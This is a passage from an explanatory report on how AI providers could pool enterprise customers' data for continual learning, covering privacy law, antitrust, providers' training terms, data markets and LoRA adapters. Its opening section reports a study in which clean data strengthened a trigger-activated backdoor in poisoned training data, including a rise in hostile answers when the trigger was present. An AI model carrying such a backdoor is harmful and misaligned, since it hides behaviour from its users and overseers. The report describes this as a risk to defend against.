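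*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found that checking each customer's data before adding it to the pool may not be enough. Some poisoned data had little effect when a model trained on it alone, but adding clean data sometimes made the model learn a backdoor, though most people would expect clean data to dilute the poison. In one harmless demonstration, a model trained only on the poisoned data never answered in German. With clean data added, it answered in German 72% of the time when the trigger was present and never when it was absent.

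A similar experiment used examples of a model cheating on tasks. Adding clean data raised the rate of harmful or hostile answers from 6.7% to 15.7% when the trigger was present, and left the rate about the same when it was absent. The researchers suggest that the model learns when to show the behavior by contrast with the clean data.

A pool mixes each customer's data with everyone else's, so a batch that passes inspection by itself could still do harm once it is mixed in. The provider would have to test the combined model too, and could still miss a trigger it didn't think to try. The experiments used models with at most eight billion weights. Unrelated data weakened the effect, so a pool that covers many industries may be less exposed than one made up only of insurers.

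Protecting privacy can make poisoning harder or easier. Differential privacy caps each record's influence on training and adds noise, which limits what a few bad records can do. Federated learning can make poisoning easier because the provider can't read the records and has to judge each customer's contribution from changes in the weights.

### Duties to the people in the records

The law may prevent a firm from sharing its records even if it wants to. Insurance claim files, for example, contain names, bank details and descriptions of injuries. Article 5 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires organizations to collect personal data for specified purposes and forbids later uses incompatible with those purposes. A policyholder might send an insurer photographs and a phone number to get a ceiling repaired. Whether the insurer may use them to train a model for other insurers depends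 on several factors in Article 6, including how closely the two purposes are linked, how sensitive the data are and what safeguards apply.

The provider is usually a "processor" while it runs the agent on the insurer's instructions. If it decides to train its own product on the files, it counts as a "controller" under Article 28 and needs its own legal basis for using them.

Article 17 lets people demand the erasure of their data in some circumstances, such as when they withdraw the consent its use depended on. The insurer can delete the claim file, but the law is less clear about a model trained on it. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, said in a December 2024 opinion that such a model counts as anonymous only if the chance of it revealing the personal data used to train it is insignificant. Extraction tests could therefore help decide whether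 a right to erasure extends to the model's weights.

Health care and banking add duties of confidentiality. Under the US HIPAA Privacy Rule, a company that processes patient records for a hospital may use them only as the rule and its contract with the hospital allow. The rule lets such a company combine several hospitals' records for analyses that support those hospitals' own operations. That might cover a shared tool for the same hospitals, but it seems a weak basis for training a general product. These limits do not apply to records that meet the rule's standard for removing identifying details.

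In England, the 1924 case *Tournier v National Provincial and Union Bank of England* established that banks owe their customers a duty of confidence, with exceptions, including when the customer consents. Swiss banking law makes deliberate breaches a crime. These duties protect the bank's customers, so the bank can't remove them by signing an agreement with its AI provider.

Trade secret law protects a firm's know-how only if the firm tries to keep it secret. The EU's 2016 Trade Secrets Directive requires "reasonable steps under the circumstances," and US federal law has a similar test. An insurer that uses an outside provider can probably meet this test if the contract forbids reuse. It would find it much harder to argue that it kept its forged-invoice method secret while contributing it to a pool meant to teach other insurers. The directive also generally allows people to discover a secret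 by testing a product they lawfully possess, so a rival might be able to work out the method lawfully by questioning the shared model.

### Competitors with the same supplier

Competition law can restrict pooling even when every firm agrees to it. The closest example is the US case against RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. According to the Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), RealPage collected private data from competing landlords, including rental applications, new leases and renewal offers, and used it to train its models and recommend prices to those landlords. Each landlord had its own agreement with RealPage, but the department alleged that together these agreements amounted to unlawful information sharing and helped landlords align their prices.

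RealPage settled in November 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that it would pay no damages and admit no wrongdoing, and WSOC-TV reports that a judge has approved the settlement. Its terms treat using a model and training one differently:

| Activity | Main limits on private data from competing landlords |
|---|---|
| Recommending a rent | RealPage may not use them, apart from narrow exceptions such as data from another metropolitan area for a building with too little history |
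| Training a model | The data must be at least 12 months old and must not come from a current lease. Most uses of actual rents are banned |

RealPage's existing models also may not distinguish between areas smaller than a state, and new ones may not distinguish between areas within the country at all. The company must retrain any model that breaks these rules.

The department stressed that the right limits depend on the industry and the facts, so the terms don't automatically apply to other AI providers. Still, the terms suggest that US authorities can accept some pooled training if the data are too old and too general to reveal competitors' current plans. A 12-month delay would ruin a learning loop like Cursor's, which retrains on the latest reactions every few hours. It would matter less for the ceiling claim, because a model could learn the same lesson from it a year later.

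For insurers, the legal risk probably depends on what the shared agent decides. A model that helped competing insurers set premiums would closely resemble RealPage's software. One that spotted forged invoices would be easier to defend, because it would cut costs without revealing anyone's prices. One that interpreted policy exclusions would fall somewhere in between. If it led every insurer to refuse the same claims, policyholders couldn't get better treatment by switching.

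The department also accused RealPage of monopolizing, or trying to monopolize, the market for rent-setting software. It alleged that the company had collected so much private data from landlords that other software makers couldn't compete without making similar agreements. A provider whose collective learning loop gave it a lasting lead could face the same accusation.

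## What providers may train on now, and how they seek more

Large AI providers already pool experience from millions of people, mostly those with personal accounts. Under their standard terms, they don't train on a business customer's data unless the business agrees, so the two insurers' claims would stay out of the shared model by default. But if a claims handler pasted a claim into a personal account, the consumer terms would apply to it.

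### Personal and business accounts

Under OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, updated on March 13, 2026, the company may train on conversations from personal ChatGPT accounts unless the user opts out. Opting out covers only new conversations. By default, OpenAI doesn't train on data from business accounts or its API, which companies use to build its models into their own software.

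Anthropic moved to a similar arrangement on August 28, 2025. Its *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) gave people on the Free, Pro and Max plans until October 8 to decide whether Anthropic could train on their chats and coding sessions. They could refuse and keep using Claude, but they had to choose. Anthropic described this as giving users a choice, while its privacy policy, as quoted by ConductAtlas, permits training "unless you opt out." People can change their minds later, but their data will remain in finished models and in training runs already under way, according to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*

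Staff at business customers can also send data for training without quite meaning to. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, pressing the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button sends the company the entire conversation, which it may then train on. A claims handler who gave a thumbs-down to the draft refusal of the ruined-ceiling claim would share everything she had typed or pasted into that session. The insurer can switch the buttons off.

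GitHub, the Microsoft subsidiary that makes Copilot, announced its own change on March 25, 2026. According to *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026), GitHub doesn't train on the stored contents of private projects, but it may train on pieces of them that pass through Copilot when someone on an individual plan uses it. GitHub may share these data with Microsoft, but not with outside model providers.

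Google's terms in late 2025 drew the same line between its consumer Gemini app and the version in Workspace, its office software for businesses.

| Account and date of terms | Training by default | Choice offered | Retention period | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: personal ChatGPT (March 2026) | Yes | Opt out | Up to 30 days for temporary chats | No training on temporary chats |
| OpenAI: business ChatGPT and API (March 2026) | No | API customers can opt in | None for customers with a zero-retention agreement | Feedback that API customers choose to share |
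| Anthropic: personal Claude (August 2025, still in force) | User must choose | Change the setting at any time | Five years with training, 30 days without | Feedback, for five years; chats flagged for safety, for two |
| Anthropic: business Claude and API (2026) | No | Opt in for coding sessions | 30 days for the API | Feedback, for five years; chats flagged for safety, for two |
| GitHub: individual Copilot plans (April 2026) | Yes | Opt out | No period announced | No training on stored private code |
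| GitHub: business Copilot plans (April 2026) | No | None announced | No period announced | None announced |
| Google: Gemini app (late 2025) | Yes | Turn off saved activity | 18 months unless the user changes it | Chats that human reviewers have read, for three years |
| Google: Gemini in Workspace (late 2025) | No | Customer can give permission | Set by the customer | None |

Under the safety exception for personal Claude accounts, Anthropic may use flagged chats to train the models that detect misuse, even if the user has opted out.

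These terms cover only the model's provider. PYMNTS's *Enterprise SaaS Contracts Are Secret AI Training Licenses* (2026) reports that standard clauses in business software agreements give AI vendors broad rights to train on source code, financial records and legal documents. An insurer whose model provider doesn't train on its data could still be letting the company that runs its document system train on the same claim files.

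### What it costs to ask

A provider that wants more data from businesses has to pay some of them to agree, and it may lose others who dislike being asked. Asking makes sense only if

V > s × d + l × m

where V is what the resulting improvement in the model is worth to the provider, s is the number of customers who share, d is the discount each of them receives, l is the number who leave and m is the yearly profit from each customer.

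Suppose a provider has 1,000 business customers. Each pays $100,000 a year and costs $60,000 to serve, leaving $40,000 in profit. The provider offers a 10% discount for sharing. If 300 customers accept and 20 leave, the discounts cost $3 million and the departures $0.8 million. Suppose also that the provider expects a better model to bring in $20 million next year. The decision then depends on how much of that improvement comes from the shared data:

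| Share of improvement from customers' data | Value of the data | Cost of asking | Gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $1.0 million | $3.8 million | −$2.8 million |
| 19% | $3.8 million | $3.8 million | 0 |
| 50% | $10.0 million | $3.8 million | +$6.2 million |

At 5%, the provider should not ask its customers to share data. At 50%, it could triple the discount, to about $30,700 per customer, before asking stopped being worthwhile. It could also make data sharing a condition of service, without a discount. Data worth $10 million would make up for losing 250 customers, a quarter of the total, while data worth $1 million would make up for losing only 25.

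How many customers leave depends on what other providers promise. If every competitor guaranteed never to train on business data, perhaps 200 customers would leave instead of 20. Asking would then cost the provider $11 million, and it would lose money even if customers' data supplied half of its progress. This probably helps explain why the main providers' business terms are so similar. The terms could also change quickly, because once several providers ask, an unhappy customer has fewer places to go.

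V includes only what customers' data add to what the provider can learn elsewhere. A provider that can buy or imitate most of the same experience has less reason to ask customers for their data.

### Patel's predictions and the offers so far

Dwarkesh Patel's August 2026 predictions correspond to the 50% row. In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, he expects that if models come to improve mainly through use, providers will subsidize customers who share data and may keep their best models from those who refuse. He also expects earlier releases, because a model gains no outside experience while it stays inside the company.

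Providers had already been offering subsidies for more than a year. OpenAI launched its program in December 2024, planned to end it the following February, then extended it, and it still exists. According to OpenAI's *Sharing feedback, evaluation and fine-tuning data, and API inputs and outputs*, eligible organizations that share their API traffic get up to 1 million free tokens a day on larger models and 10 million on smaller ones. At illustrative prices of $5 and 50 cents per million tokens, the full allowance is worth $10 a day, or $3,650 a year, which is useful to a small software company but trivial to one paying $100,000.

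OpenAI doesn't seem to be seeking large companies' know-how with this offer. Enterprise customers can't share their traffic under it, and OpenAI asks everyone else to leave out "any sensitive, confidential, or proprietary information," which includes the larger insurer's method for spotting forged invoices.

Anthropic has a program for businesses willing to share their Claude Code sessions. In mid-2025, it offered members a 30% discount, which ended on July 31. The program continues, but Anthropic's *About the Development Partner Program* no longer mentions any payment. Four weeks after the discount ended, Anthropic announced that it would train on coding sessions from personal accounts, which may have given it much the same data for free.

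xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, was more generous to small customers. xAI's *Free Credits Program* offered $150 of free use a month to teams that shared their API requests and had already spent at least $5. A team that joined couldn't opt out again.

Anthropic has since gone back to large discounts, now in exchange for loyalty. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Is Offering 30% Discounts to Win Bigger AI Budgets*, passes on a report that some of its largest customers can get more than 30% off, with the best rates reserved for those that prove they spend a set share of their AI budget with Anthropic. So in November 2026, Anthropic apparently valued a large customer's loyalty more than its data. That fits the 5% row better than the 50% row, although a customer that uses one provider for most of its work may be easier to persuade to share data later.

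The prediction about withholding the best models has come true only in a limited sense. Since June 9, 2026, businesses that normally let Anthropic store nothing have had to accept 30 days of storage to use its strongest models, Mythos and Fable. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives misuse as the reason. An attacker may send hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request, hoping that one works, and Anthropic can't see the pattern if it deletes each request immediately. Anthropic promised not to train new Claude models on the stored data, according to a statement that a commenter quotes in lebovic's forum thread *Anthropic requires 30 day data retention for Fable and Mythos*.

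Anthropic therefore withholds its best models from businesses that refuse storage, but not from those that refuse training. Nvidia, Palantir and other companies placed restrictions on advanced models, which Tom's Hardware attributes to the June change. If customers react this way to temporary storage for safety, a demand for training rights would presumably drive more of them away.

Other providers have done the opposite of what Patel predicted. GitHub promises that people who opt out will keep all of Copilot's AI features. OpenAI's free tokens cover models up to GPT-5.6 but not the newer GPT-6 Astra, so customers who share data get cheaper access to older models.

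As for early release, Patel points out that Anthropic had been using Mythos internally since February but released it to the public only in June. A competitor with a slightly worse model could have spent those four months learning from users. But under current terms, Anthropic would have gained training data mainly from personal accounts, so it gave up less data by waiting. It also worked on extra safeguards against cyberattacks and biological misuse before offering the model widely as Fable 5. Cursor releases new versions every few hours to collect fresh reactions, but these are small updates to a coding tool. There seems to be no public case of a provider releasing a major model early to start learning from users sooner.

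### Personal accounts, employees and experts

Data from personal accounts is the easiest substitute for business data to get. It includes real requests and reactions, some of them from freelancers and small firms that do all their work on an individual plan. It covers programming, writing and research well, but is weaker where the right answer depends on a company's own files. According to the consumer version of Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, the company doesn't train on the raw contents of connected services such as Google Drive unless the user copies them into the chat. Anthropic might therefore learn that a user rejected an answer about a slow leak without seeing the policy that made the answer wrong.

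A provider can also train on data from its own employees. GitHub spent a year adding data from Microsoft staff to Copilot's training and reported "meaningful improvements," including higher acceptance rates in several programming languages, though it gave no figures. GitHub planned to add data from its own staff next. Large technology companies also employ lawyers, accountants and salespeople, so this source could cover work well beyond programming, though it doesn't cover insurance claims, nursing or plumbing.

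For those, a provider can pay people who have done the job. OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance* lists outside partnerships and material from its own researchers among its sources, alongside the public internet. A retired claims handler could write out 200 decisions with the reasons for each. The reasons would be an advantage over real traces, because busy handlers seldom explain their decisions. But experts can describe only the knowledge they are aware of having. The cases they invent also tend to make more sense than real claim files, which may contain two contradictory plumber's reports and a photograph of the wrong ceiling.

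### Buying a company's records

Since 2025, AI companies have been buying messy internal work records. A report by the Chinese news agency 财联社, *报价30万美元！AI开始“吃”倒闭公司的聊天记录了* (2026), uses a computer fault to explain why they want them. A support ticket records that an employee can't log in, engineers discuss the cause in a chat, an email describes the solution, and the code history contains the repair. Each record is dull, but together they show how people got from a problem to a fix. The public internet has very little material like this.

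Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports Rise of Startup Data Sales to AI Labs* (2026) describes a failed cryptocurrency startup whose founder got about $25,000 for its code and expected around $15,000 more for its files and messages. SimpleClosure, which helps companies shut down, had handled over 150 such deals since April and said that 47% of its shutdowns now included a sale of code or data.

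The largest known sale is of records from Spirit Airlines, which shut down in May 2026. Google bought them for $10 million, outbidding the data company Mercor. They included about 100 million emails and 500 million Microsoft Teams messages, at less than two cents each. Smalley (2026), in *Judge signs off on sale of Spirit Airlines’ data to Google*, reports that a judge approved the deal on November 17. By then, objections from the flight attendants' union and 121 federal lawmakers had led Google to exclude medical, disciplinary and some other records. Google also agreed to remove identifying details and have an independent assessor check the result.

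A bankrupt airline is an unusually willing seller because it has no competitors to worry about, no future price negotiations with its AI provider, and creditors who want the money. Companies still in business have to consider both competitors and future negotiations. Mercor offered up to $300,000 for the records of Warmly, a startup that made AI agents, eight days after Warmly announced that the software company HubSpot would acquire it. Warmly's founder turned down that offer and several similar ones.

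Brokers are nevertheless trying to persuade companies to sell. Newsroom America's *WIRED Reports Data Brokers Pitching Corporate Files to AI Labs* (2026) describes pitches offering one-time fees of $350,000 to $1.8 million for internal documents, emails, chats and tickets. The data company Protege, which helps firms work out what they can sell, handled at least $100 million in deals in the first part of 2026, up from about $30 million in the same period of 2025. Business Quarter's *OOAK commercialises corporate data for AI* (2026) reports that OOAK, a startup that sells historical company records, claims annualized revenue of more than $100 million. Most of these figures come from companies that profit from the trade, but the growth suggests that AI developers find the records useful.

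Removing names doesn't resolve the competitive objection. Brown (2026), in *Customer data for AI use*, imagines a manufacturer that gives a software company 20 years of equipment-failure records with every name and serial number deleted. A model could still learn from them which faults matter, what early warning signs look like and which repairs work. A model could also still learn from the larger insurer's forged invoices if the names were removed.

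Employees may object for different reasons. *Politicians Scrambling to Ban Companies From Training AI on Your Work Emails* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a Washington state bill that would stop employers from selling workers' communications for AI training, even with identifying details removed. The bill's sponsor, Mary Fosse, said employers can now treat these messages "like scrap metal." The bill also targets employers that train their own models on such messages, so it could limit what providers learn from their own staff.

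### Simulated workplaces and counts of failures

Old records show what people did, but not what would have happened if an AI agent had done something else. Some companies therefore turn the records into simulated workplaces. Surge AI buys companies' records to build what it calls gyms, where agents practice tasks and receive scores. Nick Heiner, who leads that work, told MIT Technology Review that one company's chat history can be worth more than another's chats, emails and calendars combined if its conversations are varied and deep enough.

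In a gym for claims handling, an agent could attempt the ceiling claim a thousand times without denying a real policyholder payment. Scoring those attempts is the weak point, because someone has to decide whether paying was correct, and a simulated policyholder may accept a letter that a real one would take to a lawyer. As of October 2026, no company had published a test comparing training on real company data with the alternatives, so it's hard to say how much company records improve the gyms built from them.

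Providers can also learn which tasks their agents fail at without training on what customers wrote. Tom's Hardware notes that OpenAI and Anthropic collect data about how business customers use their products. Anthropic says it combines and anonymizes these data and doesn't train models on them. Anthropic may also anonymize a business's data for research or statistics if the contract allows it.

Suppose such a count shows that handlers overrule the agent on 2% of all water-damage claims but on 30% of those where the water came from another property. The provider now knows where to focus its paid experts and which claims to simulate, but not why the handlers disagreed.

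Some user signals are much more useful for training than others. In a talk for the investment firm Sequoia Capital, Arjun Karanam, a co-founder of the AI training company Trajectory, called thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings "incredibly noisy." Programmers often accept an agent's code and discover several changes later that it broke something. Karanam prefers edits, undos and retries, especially where the user or the agent eventually reached a correct answer, because a complaint shows only that something went wrong.

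Karanam also described a way to approximate customers' data without training on it. A company measures the patterns in the data, generates artificial examples and checks that they follow the same patterns. In the insurers' case, the provider might generate 10,000 imaginary claims with the same mix of leaks, fires and thefts. This would help protect policyholders' privacy but would do less to protect the insurer's know-how, because claims that reproduce its decisions more faithfully also reveal more of its methods. The approach also does little for rare cases, because it is hard to measure a pattern from one or two examples.

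### What providers can't get elsewhere

How well the substitutes work depends on the kind of knowledge:

| Knowledge | Best substitute | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Professional methods, such as assessing water damage | Paid experts | Little, but covering every occupation is expensive |
| Working across common software | Simulations and the provider's own staff | Unusual systems that only a few firms use |
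| How a problem moves through a company | Purchased records | Recent practice, and industries where few firms sell |
| One firm's unwritten rules | Almost none | Nearly everything, unless that firm sells its records |
| Rare cases and results that take months to appear | Purchased records from large firms | Most cases, and how people respond to an AI agent's decisions |

The substitutes cover most of what many firms have in common, which lowers V and gives a provider less reason to ask for everything. They handle one firm's unwritten rules badly, but pooling would too, because those rules can mislead an agent at other firms. An agent can learn the rules at the firm that uses them without adding them to the shared model.

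Rare cases are different, because another firm could use them and there are few other sources for them. A provider could ask for only these. The larger insurer might refuse to hand over 10,000 claims but agree to share 50 unusual ones, with the names removed and the final outcomes attached. This would reveal much less about how the insurer works, and a claims handler might have time to explain the decision in each one.

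## How adapters hold learned knowledge, and what they cost to serve

Even if the larger insurer shared 50 unusual claims, it could keep the other 9,950 for its own agent. Under the modular proposal, what the agent learns from those claims goes into an adapter or another module, and the base model stays the same for every customer. The insurer can attach, update, roll back or remove the module.

### Where the proposal comes from

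The technique of adding new weights for each task a model has to learn is older than its use for business know-how. Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) list research on it going back to 2016 in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*. In February 2025, Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, suggested building whole models this way.

Dean said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that Google had to settle on one mix of data before training each model. Including more text in other languages could leave less room for code, making the model better at those languages but worse at coding. He would rather have small groups train separate pieces, such as one for Southeast Asian languages or one for Haskell programming, and attach them to a larger model. A hundred teams at Google, and people elsewhere, could then improve the same model at once. He called this "a form of continual learning."

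Dean also saw modules as a way to keep data separate. Google could train some on its internal data and let only its employees use them. Other companies could add their own modules, which Google would run in its cloud. A module trained on certain YouTube data might work only inside YouTube. His colleague Noam Shazeer liked the idea of a piece of the model trained just for him, with knowledge of all his private data.

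To improve one module, Dean would freeze the rest of the model, swap in a new version and compare the results. Shazeer explained that laboratories usually start from scratch because it is easier to learn from an experiment that compares two complete training runs. But he agreed that changing one part could make research much cheaper.

This was still an ambition. Google's Pathways software could already support such a model, but Google wasn't using that ability to train Gemini, and Dean wanted evidence that the approach worked. Gemini 1.5 Pro was a mixture of experts, a model with many sections ("experts") and a router that sends each token to only a few of them. Dean imagined experts that differed a hundredfold or more in size and grew wherever the model needed more skill. Adapters are a much more modest version of this idea, and companies can already use them.

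### Two thin matrices

Most of a model's weights are in large tables of numbers called matrices. The model represents each token as a list of numbers, and a matrix turns one list into another by multiplying and adding. A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns contains 16,777,216 weights, and ordinary training can change all of them.

The most common kind of adapter uses low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which dates from 2021. It leaves the original matrix W alone and adds a correction made from two thin matrices, B and A:

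W′ = W + γBA

Here γ is a fixed number that sets the strength of the correction. If B has 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and A has 16 rows and 4,096 columns, their product has the same shape as W. The number 16 is called the rank. The adapter stores

4,096 × 16 + 16 × 4,096 = 131,072

numbers, or about 0.8% as many as W.

A tiny case shows what the adapter gives up in return. If B is a column containing 1, 2 and 0, and A is a row containing 3, 0 and 1, their product is

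| | | |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 6 | 0 | 2 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

For a 3-by-3 weight matrix, a rank-1 LoRA adapter stores six numbers that produce nine corrections, but every row of corrections is a multiple of the same pattern. At rank 16, each row of corrections to a larger matrix can combine 16 patterns. LoRA therefore works well if what the model has to learn is simple compared with what it already knows.

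Training and use go as follows:

1. A starts with random numbers and B with zeros. Their product is zero, so the model behaves exactly as it did before.
2. The training program runs the insurer's claims through the model, measures the errors and adjusts only A and B.
3. When the agent is at work, each token's list of 4,096 numbers goes through W as usual. It also goes through A, which reduces it to 16 numbers, and then through B, which expands it to 4,096 again.
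4. The model multiplies the second result by γ and adds it to the first.

Leaving out A and B restores the original model. A real model has many matrices, and each gets its own A and B. Figures in *LoRA Without Regret*, which the researcher John Schulman wrote with the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, imply that a rank-16 adapter for all the matrices of Llama-3.1-8B has about 44 million numbers. That is roughly half a percent of the model's eight billion weights.

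### A monthly update at the insurer

Suppose the larger insurer updates its adapter monthly. In the latest month, its agent processed 800 claims, and the handlers overruled it on 60, including the ruined ceiling.

1. **Collect.** The insurer saves the 800 traces, with the corrections and final payments.
2. **Filter.** Its staff leave out claims still in dispute and corrections that other handlers disagree with. They delete phone numbers and bank details, and set aside some claims for testing.
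3. **Train.** The provider, or the insurer itself, trains a new A and B on the remaining claims, mixing old and new to limit forgetting.
4. **Test.** The new adapter and the current one both decide the claims that were set aside. The insurer also checks that the agent can still add up an invoice and write a civil letter, and that it doesn't recite old claim files.
5. **Attach.** The new adapter handles one claim in twenty for a week, and then all of them.
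6. **Roll back.** If complaints rise, the insurer loads last month's file.

Rolling back removes everything the agent learned that month, including the good lessons. Removing only the ceiling claim requires retraining the adapter, which is cheap. Thinking Machines calculates that LoRA needs slightly more than two-thirds of the arithmetic of ordinary training. For a large model that uses 37 billion weights per token, one pass through ten million tokens of claims would take about 1.5 × 10¹⁸ operations. One GPU, the type of chip that runs most AI models, would take about an hour to do this at 400 trillion operations a second, although a model this large needs several GPUs, which would share the work. In the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Reiner Pope*, Pope, who runs the chip company MatX, uses a rental price of around $2 per GPU hour. Even if real training were 20 times less efficient, a pass would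 cost about $40. The insurer could afford to retrain whenever a policyholder asked it to delete a claim, though testing the new version would take more staff time.

The training step is difficult because traces seldom include a perfect answer to imitate. *Bringing Continual Learning into Enterprises* (Denton, 2026) describes how the company Applied Compute addresses this with distillation. Its method resembles the earlier one for learning from users' objections, but it replaces the objection with a hint, such as a warning that the model has been granting refunds too readily. Many of Applied Compute's customers hand over a single batch of old traces. Others could supply a batch every day, and a few are willing to let the model learn while it serves live requests.

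In one test, an agent that repaired software often kept investigating and never submitted its work. Training with a hint on old traces raised the share of tasks it formally submitted from about 22% to 60%, and its repairs passed the software's tests about as often as before. Another customer's coding agent had to write links in an unusual format. Rewarding correct links made the agent worse at programming, as did training it on correct examples. Applied Compute then wrote a separate hint about what had gone wrong in each attempt, which raised the share of correct links from about 15% to 80%, while giving the same reminder every time helped far less.

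Denton also found that a hint works best at the step where the mistake happens. For the ceiling claim, that would be where the agent reads the slow-leak exclusion, not at the top of the file. But both lessons were narrow and easy to check, whereas a decision to pay for a ceiling may look right until an auditor sees it. Denton doesn't say whether the training changed all the weights or only an adapter, but hints could train either.

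### How much an adapter can learn

Researchers long regarded LoRA as a compromise. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Frankle, Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) compared it with full training on programming and mathematics, using either about 100,000 prompt-response pairs or about 20 billion tokens of text. Adapters disturbed the model's other abilities less but also learned less of the new material.

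Thinking Machines found that this disadvantage disappears when the adapter covers all the model's layers, especially the large blocks that contain most of the weights, and is large enough for the data. Many earlier adapters covered only the attention layers, which relate the words in a text to one another. On small and medium-sized collections of instructions and reasoning problems, adapters that met both conditions learned as much from each example as full training did. When the data exceeded an adapter's capacity, the adapter kept learning, but more slowly.

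The insurer can estimate how much adapter capacity it needs. Thinking Machines cites research showing that networks can store about two bits of information per weight, and estimates that typical training text contains about one bit per token that a model can't already predict.

| Claims to learn from | Information in the text | Capacity at rank 16 | Capacity at rank 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One insurer: 10,000 claims, 10 million tokens | 10 million bits | 88 million bits | 1.4 billion bits |
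| 100 such insurers: 1 million claims, 1 billion tokens | 1 billion bits | 88 million bits | 1.4 billion bits |

These capacities are for Llama-3.1-8B. A small adapter has almost nine times the room needed to memorize every word of one insurer's claims. Claims from 100 insurers would overfill it, but a larger adapter could hold them. Learning how to decide claims should take less room than memorizing them, so these estimates probably overstate the room needed. Adapters seem big enough for one firm's knowledge, unless its agents produce far more text than this insurer's do.

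An agent that learns only from whether it succeeded needs even less room, because each attempt supplies about one bit of information, however long it was. In one of Thinking Machines' tests, a model made 32 attempts at each of about 10,000 mathematics problems, or about 320,000 bits in total. A rank-1 adapter with about three million numbers did as well as full training. But if the insurer records only that the agent was wrong about the ceiling, it gets just one bit from a claim that took weeks to settle, while the handler's explanation contains much more information.

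An adapter with enough capacity may still not learn quickly from a few examples. In Mirtaheri and colleagues' short tests, an adapter alone helped much less on average than past attempts kept in context. The insurer would probably do best to keep last week's corrections as notes and train them into the adapter at the end of the month.

### What the model forgets

Thinking Machines measured what adapters learned but not what knowledge the model lost. Lin and colleagues tested for lost knowledge by training a model with 1.3 billion weights on 1,000 trivia facts, one at a time, rephrasing each fact many times. They then tested the model on a separate set of general-knowledge questions.

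| Training method | Fall in score on the other questions |
|---|---|
| All weights | 89% |
| LoRA adapter | 71% |
| Sparse memory | 11% |

Sparse memory is another type of module. Lin and colleagues replaced a large block in the middle of the model with a memory of one million slots, of which each token uses only a few. For each new fact, they found the slots that the model used heavily for that fact but rarely for ordinary text, much as a search engine picks out the distinctive words on a page. They trained just 500 of these slots and froze everything else. The model learned the facts at least as well as with the other methods.

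The 71% is alarming, but the test was unusually harsh because training on one fact at a time encourages forgetting. An insurer that mixes a month's claims with its older ones should do better. The loss lasts only while the adapter is attached, but the agent needs its general knowledge then, while it is settling claims, so the insurer still has to check the agent's ordinary skills.

A provider could treat the changed slots as a module too. Five hundred slots contain 512,000 numbers, few enough to save and restore. But later lessons may change some of the same slots, which would make it hard to remove an earlier lesson cleanly.

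Lin and colleagues used a model that had memory layers from the start, whereas *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds them to models that have already been trained. It again reports quick learning with little forgetting, while training all the weights taught the model little and badly damaged its mathematical reasoning. This makes sparse memory more practical, but LoRA is still much easier to use with existing software.

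### Adapters generated from a document

A monthly update is slow compared with a written note, which works the same afternoon. Some newer systems produce an adapter almost immediately. They use a hypernetwork, a network whose output is the weights of another network. *Doc-to-LoRA* (2026) applies this to documents, and *Doc2LoRA Provides Decodable Representations of Scientific Ideas* (2026) sets out the steps:

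1. The base model reads the document and produces a list of numbers for every token.
2. The hypernetwork compresses these lists into a compact summary.
3. It converts the summary into a pair of matrices, A and B, for each layer it modifies.
4. The base model attaches them and answers questions as if the document were in its context.

Earlier ways of training a document into a model usually required a separate, compute-intensive round of training for each document. *Latent Merger* (2026) explains that a hypernetwork moves that computation to the start: it is trained once on many documents, and each new document then takes a single pass.

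*vSFT* (2026) uses a hypernetwork to update an agent from a supervisor's comments while the agent works. It also notes that the owner can store and edit this kind of adapter as text and turn it into weights only when needed. The claims handler could write that the slow-leak exclusion doesn't apply when the leak began in someone else's flat, and the agent would have a new adapter before the next claim. If the rule turned out to be wrong, she could delete the sentence and regenerate the adapter. The knowledge would take up no space in the context, but people could still read and correct it, which is the main advantage of notes.

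The largest system of this kind so far is still imprecise. *Internalizer* (2026) generates adapters for DeepSeek V4 Flash, a model with 284 billion weights, from documents of up to 4,096 tokens. With the adapter attached and the document absent from its context, the model's first guess at the document's next token was right 84.9% of the time. The base model alone was right about 63% of the time, because much of any text is predictable. The adapter therefore cut the error rate by about three-fifths.

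In the test, the model predicted each token from the correct preceding text. If its errors were independent, it would get 20 tokens in a row right only about 4% of the time. The errors probably fall most often on names, dates and amounts, which an insurer must get right, so its agent should still look up the policy wording. The developers call their system a basis to build on and haven't yet measured whether its adapters help with real tasks.

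### Why requests have to share weights

To produce one token, a GPU has to move the model's weights from its memory to the circuits that do the arithmetic. Fetching a weight takes far longer than multiplying by it, so with only one request in progress, the circuits are idle most of the time. Providers therefore process many customers' requests together in a batch, which lets the GPU fetch each weight once and use it for every request in the batch.

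Dwarkesh Patel estimated in *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* that DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with publicly available weights, runs efficiently only with more than 2,400 requests in progress. The estimate comes from Pope's lecture, which compares two times:

time for arithmetic = B × N_active / C

time to fetch the weights = N_total / M

B is the number of requests in the batch, each of which receives one new token. C is the number of multiplications the GPU can do per second, and M is the number of weights it can fetch per second. N_total is the number of weights in the model, and N_active is the number each token uses. The last two differ because DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture of experts. In a large batch, nearly every expert has a token to process, so the GPU has to fetch them all.

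The GPU is fully busy when the two times are equal, which gives

B = (C / M) × (N_total / N_active)

Pope puts C / M at about 300 for most GPUs. He assumed that each token uses 32 of DeepSeek-V3's 256 experts, which makes the second ratio 8 and the batch 2,400. But the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives 8 experts per token, plus one that every token uses. Of the model's 671 billion weights, 37 billion are active, so the ratio is about 18 and the batch about 5,400. Patel's "more than 2,400" is correct, but the threshold is more than twice that.

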